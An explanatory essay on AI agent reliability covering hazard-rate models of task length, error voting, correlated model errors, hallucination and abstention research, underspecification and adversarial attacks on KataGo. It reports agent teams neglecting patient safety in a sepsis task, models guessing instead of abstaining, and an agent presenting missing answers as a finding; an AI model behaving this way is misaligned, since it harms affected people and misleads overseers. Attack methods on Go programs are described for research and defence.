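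Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it, and each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, as they were when Ord wrote, each additional nine would take about two years. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026, it would take about one year.

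Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failing in each minute had stayed constant, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

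The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer number to adjust. It has held up less well since. In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises during the task if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his hypothesis was probably wrong. If hazards fall, agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

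METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit about equally well, but they differ greatly at high success rates. The table compares all three curves for the earlier example of a 27-hour horizon, with a slope of 0.6 for METR's curve, as before, and a κ of 0.6 for the Weibull.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
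| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds | 2 seconds |

Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and adds that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves like these can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, which would be an encouraging sign that they were recovering from their mistakes. Suppose that difficult and easy tasks are equally common, and that agents fail half the remaining attempts each hour on difficult tasks and never fail on easy ones. After one hour 75% of attempts survive, after two hours 62.5%, and after three 56%. The failure rate among survivors falls from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third, but only because fewer of the surviving attempts are on difficult tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility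 in a footnote to his original paper.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of falling hazards, and the results for several leading models pointed to rising ones. That reading depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which can't be tested with METR's data.

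### When one mistake leads to another

Zhao tested the assumption on a long chain of simple arithmetic. Given a starting number and two lists, the model had to multiply its last result by a number from one list and add a number from the other at each step. The first 24 steps were identical whether the chain had 24 steps or 48. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version but 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96.

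Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the difference on the first model and about half on the second. When Qwen started the second half of the chain as a new task, with the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but the results contradict LeCun's premise of a constant error rate. The error rate rose with the length of the task, so long tasks would fail even more often than a constant rate implies. Restarting from an intermediate result might prevent this, provided that something can verify the result.

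Sinha and colleagues found another reason for error rates to rise. They tested whether a model could carry out a plan over many steps when it needed neither knowledge nor planning. They gave it a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right nearly every time, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

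Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers suspect the effect comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

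Qwen models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 at 80% accuracy or better, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Self-conditioning is therefore a weakness of only some language models, but it may matter in practical use. The researchers read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them looked similar, with agents repeating earlier mistakes until the attempt failed, though they admit that such judgements are subjective.

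Removing old turns from the record helped because it left fewer of the model's own mistakes in its input. This was possible only because the running total contained everything the next step needed, whereas an agent negotiating a contract can't discard the first half of the negotiation. Asking models to recheck their work at every turn had mixed results. Some models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while others made arithmetic errors during the check.

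### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem with early computers, whose valves and relays failed often. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published an analysis of how to build a dependable machine from such parts. His basic method was to do each operation several times and take a majority vote. If each of three parts errs with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them err:

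P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is 1%, this is about 0.03%. The vote removes 97 errors in every 100.

Von Neumann's more important step was to repeat the vote throughout the calculation. Each vote then corrects a wrong signal from one part before it reaches later stages, so errors need not accumulate however long the calculation is. The voting device can fail too, which limits how reliable each stage can be. The method also works only if the parts are good enough, because a vote among parts that are usually wrong is even more likely to be wrong than a single part.

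*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models, using the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models had failed at the puzzle with far fewer disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

Their system, MAKER, uses a separate model call for each move. Each call receives only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so there is no growing record that could cause errors. It must return the next move and the new position. The software repeats the call for each step until one answer leads every other by k votes. It discards any response that is very long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that such responses often also contain mistaken reasoning about the puzzle.

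In the worst case, with a single rival answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where p is the chance that one response is correct. Suppose p is 99.9%. With no voting, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible. With a lead of two votes, the chance of a perfect run is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

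Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes for each move and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without built-in reasoning. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, which disproves any claim that language models can't be part of a very long error-free process. The size of the pieces matters because if each call had to produce 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of the responses would be entirely correct, and the cost of reaching agreement would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

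### Why the puzzle suits the method

The Tower of Hanoi is close to ideal for voting. The researchers supplied the strategy, so each call only had to apply it. A few numbers describe the whole state of the puzzle. Each step has one right answer under that strategy, so the software can count votes by looking for exact matches. The researchers knew every right answer in advance and could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. A wrong response did no harm by itself, because nothing moved until the vote was over.

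Few of these conditions apply to an agent that handles a customer's complaint. Two good replies will rarely have the same wording, so a third model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing. It may be unclear which facts from the first hour will matter in the fifth. Somebody also has to divide the job into steps, and even perfect voting on those steps won't make up for one they left out.

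Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version in which some agents propose ways to split a problem, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, which is a harder test of planning but still has exact answers. When Sinha and colleagues used majority voting on their running totals with a small Gemma model, accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below what reasoning achieved with the same amount of text. This is probably because voting removes a model's occasional slips but not the errors it tends to repeat.

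### When voters share their mistakes

The 0.03% figure for three voters assumes that they err independently. Suppose each voter still errs 1% of the time, but all the voters share a tenth of those errors. On 0.1% of tasks, every voter would then give the same wrong answer, and voting could not correct it. Three voters would have a majority error rate of about 0.12%, and adding more voters could lower it only to 0.1%, a tenth of a single voter's error rate.

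Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of shared errors even in their tidy puzzle. If errors had been independent, the first two responses should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the software accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed many of these double errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers could see no reason why some steps were so much harder than others.

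Separately built systems can still share errors. Aircraft and railway engineers had hoped that separately written software would avoid this problem, and in 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a direct test. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. The programs failed together because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they had copied from each other.

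Language models have much more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options of a four-option question would produce a match a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

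A multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often agents from different companies would make the same mistake in a week's accounting. But multiplying two models' error rates to predict how often both will fail probably gives far too low a figure. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish slips in reasoning from errors in knowledge. Slips tend to differ from one attempt to the next, so voting helps with them. If the models lack a fact, or have all learned the same falsehood, every vote may be wrong in the same way. A second model with access to different evidence, such as the customer's bank record, would be a better check than five more votes based on the first model's summary of that record.

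### Why teams of agents check less

In most companies, the agents on a team divide up the work instead of all doing the same step and voting. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what happens to safety when they do. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars a patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to 1,445 dollars. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

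In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and no more than about 5 for two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, while teams of the other models lost 12 to 17 points.

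The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Each coder tended to finish its own module and leave the behaviour of the whole system to someone else. In people, psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, for example when each bystander at an accident assumes that another has called an ambulance. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker on the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

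More reviewing did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and reviews by the manager, with and without instructions to think about safety. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and make one coder responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It also worked on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which recovered only part of the loss.

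The two goals conflicted, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different compromise between them rather than a simple mistake. The study covers only Anthropic's models. The safety lead could find problems that nobody had looked for, but it ran on the same model as the coders, so it would probably miss any that the model overlooks in every role. Voting has the same limit.

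## Can a model tell when it is wrong?

A second copy of a model will miss whatever the first tends to overlook. But if a model could recognise its own likely mistakes, it could stop and ask a person. Suppose the airline's refund agent handles 1,000 requests and decides 90% of them correctly, getting 100 wrong. If it refers 200 requests to staff at random, those will include about 20 of the mistakes, and the agent will still be right on only 90% of the 800 it keeps. If it can identify doubtful cases well enough that the 200 include 95 of the mistakes, it will get only five of the remaining 800 wrong, a success rate of 99.4%.

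Researchers call this selective answering, and each refusal to answer an abstention. It gets harder as the required accuracy rises. To be right on 99.9% of the 800 requests it keeps, the agent would have to refer more than 99 of its 100 mistakes. Staff would also have to handle the referrals, which would number 200,000 a day for an agent that received a million daily requests. A system can therefore be safe to use long before it is autonomous enough to count as an AGI under the stricter definitions.

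### Why training produces false statements

Hallucination is the best-studied failure to abstain from answering. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation, which they developed mostly at OpenAI, starts with the base model, meaning the network after it has learned to predict text but before any later training. They compare two jobs. One is to generate only valid statements. The other is to sort valid statements from invalid ones, in a mixture where half come from error-free training text and half are random errors. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Generating is therefore at least as hard as sorting, and a model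 that sorts badly must also generate errors:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements the model rates as probable appear in its output and how often they appear in the training text. Learning to predict text pushes δ towards zero.

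The factor of two arises because training text is only half of the mixture. If the model wrongly rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text, for example, that adds only 5 percentage points to the sorting error rate. If δ is zero, statements the model rates as improbable also make up 10% of its own output. Nearly all of that 10% must be false, because each true statement in it accounts for at most 1/|E| of the output.

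Models can learn grammar from its regularities, but no rule leads from a person's name to a birthday. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues estimate the errors from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. They borrow the method from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the fish in a large catch are the only ones of their species, there is about a one in five chance that the next fish will belong to a new species. In the same way, the facts a model saw once indicate how many it never saw, and it can only guess at those. With at least 99% probability,

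error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only mention of a fact, and m is the number of possible wrong answers.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 20%, the second term subtracts about 0.5 points and the third about 1.5. If δ is zero, the base model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time when people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%. They also prove that a base model with δ at zero can keep its error rate to about 20%, which is close to this minimum. With only a million mentions, the two terms together subtract much more, and the minimum drops to about 8%.

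Some errors need a different explanation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, points out that models have often invented references even though authors and journals usually mention a publication several times. It suggests that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database. Developers can reduce such errors. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, a Russian press article by Gubailovsky, reports a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever made up references.

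The theory also assumes the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counted anything in the distribution of training documents as a "fact", whether or not it was true. Real training text contains falsehoods, which models can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to be higher than their theoretical minimum.

### Tests that reward guessing

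Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

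They propose telling the model how the test will score it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner requires. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, while one with an 85% chance is worth −0.5. To demand three nines, an examiner would have to deduct 999 points for each mistake.

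Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table gives results per 100 questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The number of wrong answers is each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for each error.

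| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Abstained with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a company competing on accuracy would have no reason to adopt it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

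Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering. Even with the safeguard, GPT-5 was wrong on a quarter of the questions it answered, probably because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the check.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model, so a model that behaves well under a stated rule may not do so in ordinary use. A penalty also encourages a model to abstain but doesn't give it a good estimate of p.

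### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the stronger claim that no training method can eliminate false answers. The paper treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns an answer. A second computable function, the ground truth, gives the only correct answer to each question. A model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

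The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It numbers all the models that a program could list, at every stage of training, and all the questions. It then constructs a ground truth in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question n instead differs from the answers of all of the first n models, every model is wrong infinitely often.

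This ground truth was constructed only so that every model on the list would fail, and the proof does not show that ordinary questions resemble it. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and logic does provide real cases. No program can correctly decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic, whether one follows from the other, so a system that must always answer yes or no will get some pairs wrong.

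But the theorem doesn't set an error rate. A model that was wrong on every question longer than a million words, and right on all the others, would be wrong infinitely often, but its users would never notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can bring the probability of a false answer arbitrarily close to zero, even though the infinite set of failures remains. They don't show that this is practical, because they assume nothing about how questions relate to answers, and in the worst case the data would have to cover nearly every question that users are likely to ask. The probability also depends on who chooses the questions, and a hostile user may look for the rare questions that the model gets wrong.

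A model can also avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. The strict definition used by Xu and colleagues counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it differs from the one correct answer. In discussing the practical implications, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and add that a model that answers any question outside its training will be wrong in some possible world. They also accept that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets facts from outside its training, such as from a database.

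OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain." Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. This program would be perfectly truthful but not very useful. A system's practical value depends on how many questions it can answer before its errors become unacceptable, which in turn depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

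### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

Two models might each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first reports 80% confidence every time, so it is calibrated but does not discriminate between right and wrong answers. The second reports 95% confidence for 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which four are right. It is equally well calibrated and also discriminates, so a user can rely on the high-confidence answers and check the rest.

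On a test where t is 0.9, the second model would give only the 80 confident answers and score 76 − 4 × 9 = 40 points. The first would score 80 − 20 × 9 = −100 if it answered everything, so it would have to abstain every time and score 0. Selective answering therefore requires discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues found had improved less than calibration.

Research on the internal workings of a model suggests one reason why models struggle to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), Anthropic found a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default. A familiar person's name switches the circuit off even when the model never learned the fact in question, so the model may answer when it should say it doesn't know.

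The wording of a question can also affect whether a model reveals a gap in its knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. Six fairly small or older open models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what such a concept meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The models could often recognise that a concept was invented, yet still described it when the question implied that it existed.

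The six models' rates of false answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so some of the apparent self-knowledge was just a greater reluctance to answer.

### False answers in the newest models

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis regularly tests models' factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Each model's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The table shows the firm's results for the most accurate model on three later occasions in 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the model's accuracy and net score.

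| | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds in well under a year. The actual improvement may be larger, because the December figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than its predecessors and abstains more readily. But when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains.

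Google's Gemini 4 models are far more cautious. When Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon didn't get a question right, they gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise abstained. Their net scores were no higher than 64, so they answered at most about 65% of questions correctly, compared with Fable's 79%. Fable is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is one point. If the penalty were nine points, Fable would score 79 − 12 × 9 = −29 points per 100 questions, while a Gemini 4 model would stay above zero even if it got only 30% right. This comparison may be unfair to Fable, which might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

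The 4% figure means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. On the older set of questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis found was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably knew few of the answers.

Access to sources reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark of 950 conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% with search. Those models are about a year old, and newer ones do well on a narrower test. In 2026, Dilmegani, in *HALC-Bench*, asked models for a figure that wasn't in a very long document. Claude Fable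 5, working as an agent, avoided inventing evidence on all 204 questions, while GPT-5.5 avoided it on 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 81.4%.

These tests use only factual questions, so they don't measure whether an agent notices its own mistakes during a task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did not notice its mistake when it presented missing answers as a research finding for Epoch AI.

### Training models to abstain

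Developers can penalize wrong answers in reinforcement learning by giving a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that such a model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the threshold is 50%.

A fixed penalty for wrong answers therefore gives a model a fixed level of caution, but a model should be more cautious when checking drug doses than when suggesting film titles. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a separate model for each penalty and combines the models in a cascade. The highest penalty, λ = 20, corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 95%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains one model to follow whatever threshold the user states, and reports that the model largely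 keeps its general abilities.

These methods score each answer separately. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains discrimination more directly, by comparing a model's confidence across a set of questions. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method finds the confidence threshold that keeps errors within it. It then rewards the model for confidence scores that let more answers meet that threshold. A second reward encourages finely graded scores, so that the model doesn't give nearly every answer the same confidence.

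*Honesty over Accuracy* notes that the leading companies don't document the reward functions they use to train their reasoning models, so it is hard to say how far they have adopted such methods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets three sensible tests for any method of this kind. The training should work better than filtering out a model's low-confidence answers, the model should respond to thresholds that weren't used in training, and the improvement should hold on a different dataset. An AGI would have to pass the third test constantly, since much of its work would differ from the questions it had learned to abstain on.

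## Can failures on unfamiliar and hostile inputs be trained away?

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train a model on the rest and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. Both parts come from the same source, so this accuracy is a good estimate of the model's average accuracy on future cases from that source. It is a much poorer guide after a distribution shift, when the new cases differ from the original data. If an airline starts handling refunds for a partner company with different fare rules, an AI agent that was right 99% of the time in testing might be right on only 60% of the partner's tickets.

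The airline could add the partner's tickets to the training data. Whether repairs like this can make a system dependable depends on how many weaknesses remain and on whether fixing one also fixes others like it.

### When the data fit more than one rule

Training can go wrong even when the data contain nothing misleading. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with shortcuts that help on the training data, such as the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots on the skin, which any well-trained classifier would tend to use. In an underspecified problem, a sound rule and a bad one fit the data equally well, and which one the model learns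 depends on chance.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β measures how fast it spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

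Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day. A disease with D = 2 and β = 0.6 would produce this rate, and so would one with D = 20 and β = 0.15. In a city of a million, about 15,000 people would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 300,000 at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D. More precise counts from the same weeks would hardly help. Epidemiologists solve the problem with a different kind of evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

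The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary photographs they all scored about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

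In a medical example, ten networks trained to detect eye disease from scans varied more in accuracy on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that had checked a network's confidence scores on its old cameras could therefore be misled by those scores after buying a new type of camera.

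These networks are old and small by current standards. But the problem may be harder to notice in a large language model, because a company that can afford only one full training run can't compare it with 49 others.

### A champion that loses to a weak player

Unfamiliar cases usually arise by chance, but a hostile user searches for them. A flaw that affects one task in a million would hardly matter in ordinary use, yet someone who finds it may be able to trigger it every time. Researchers use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs designed to make a model fail.

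The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that great skill doesn't prevent such failures. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. At 4,096 visits, which means it examines roughly that many positions before a move, it is much stronger than any human.

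Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones with more search. It could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but had no access to the weights, and it had to follow the normal rules.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early, but this worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. The researchers added a rule that prevented the mistake, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. Another attacker, trained against the corrected program, got KataGo to build a large closed ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

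The attacker was a poor Go player that lost even to amateurs. It won only because KataGo misjudged the rings. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, so a confidence threshold would not have helped.

One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but he needed a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026).

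KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the experiment. He suspects that the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing a running total from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the total could keep circulating and count the same points again. Large rings probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training would do little to correct the error. If Wu is right, the practice games were underspecified in much the same way as the early epidemic data.

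### Three attempts to repair it

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the program already plays far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and beginners can quickly learn to avoid the ring trap.

The first defence came from Wu, who from December 2022 started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer. Transformers, which underlie most language models, can relate distant points directly.

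| Defence | Result against earlier attackers | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Usually won over 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on | Lost 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

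More search helped the first defence too. The researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, gives the new attacker's success rate as 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But another attacker beat the same version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It exploited KataGo's habit of giving away two stones where a rule that rarely matters stopped it from capturing back. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training in February 2024. A further attacker then won 56% of games against the May version at 65,536 visits, using a larger ring.

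The transformer's defeat is evidence against part of Wu's explanation, because the transformer also misjudged rings even though its network doesn't have to pass a total from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program trained this way faces only opponents that play as it does and so rarely encounters a ring.

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues got a better result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by alternating the two types of network layer. Their design reduced the attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. However, they tested it on 24 games from the original attacker and didn't train a new attacker against it. Both training defences in the table also did well until someone trained a new attacker against them.

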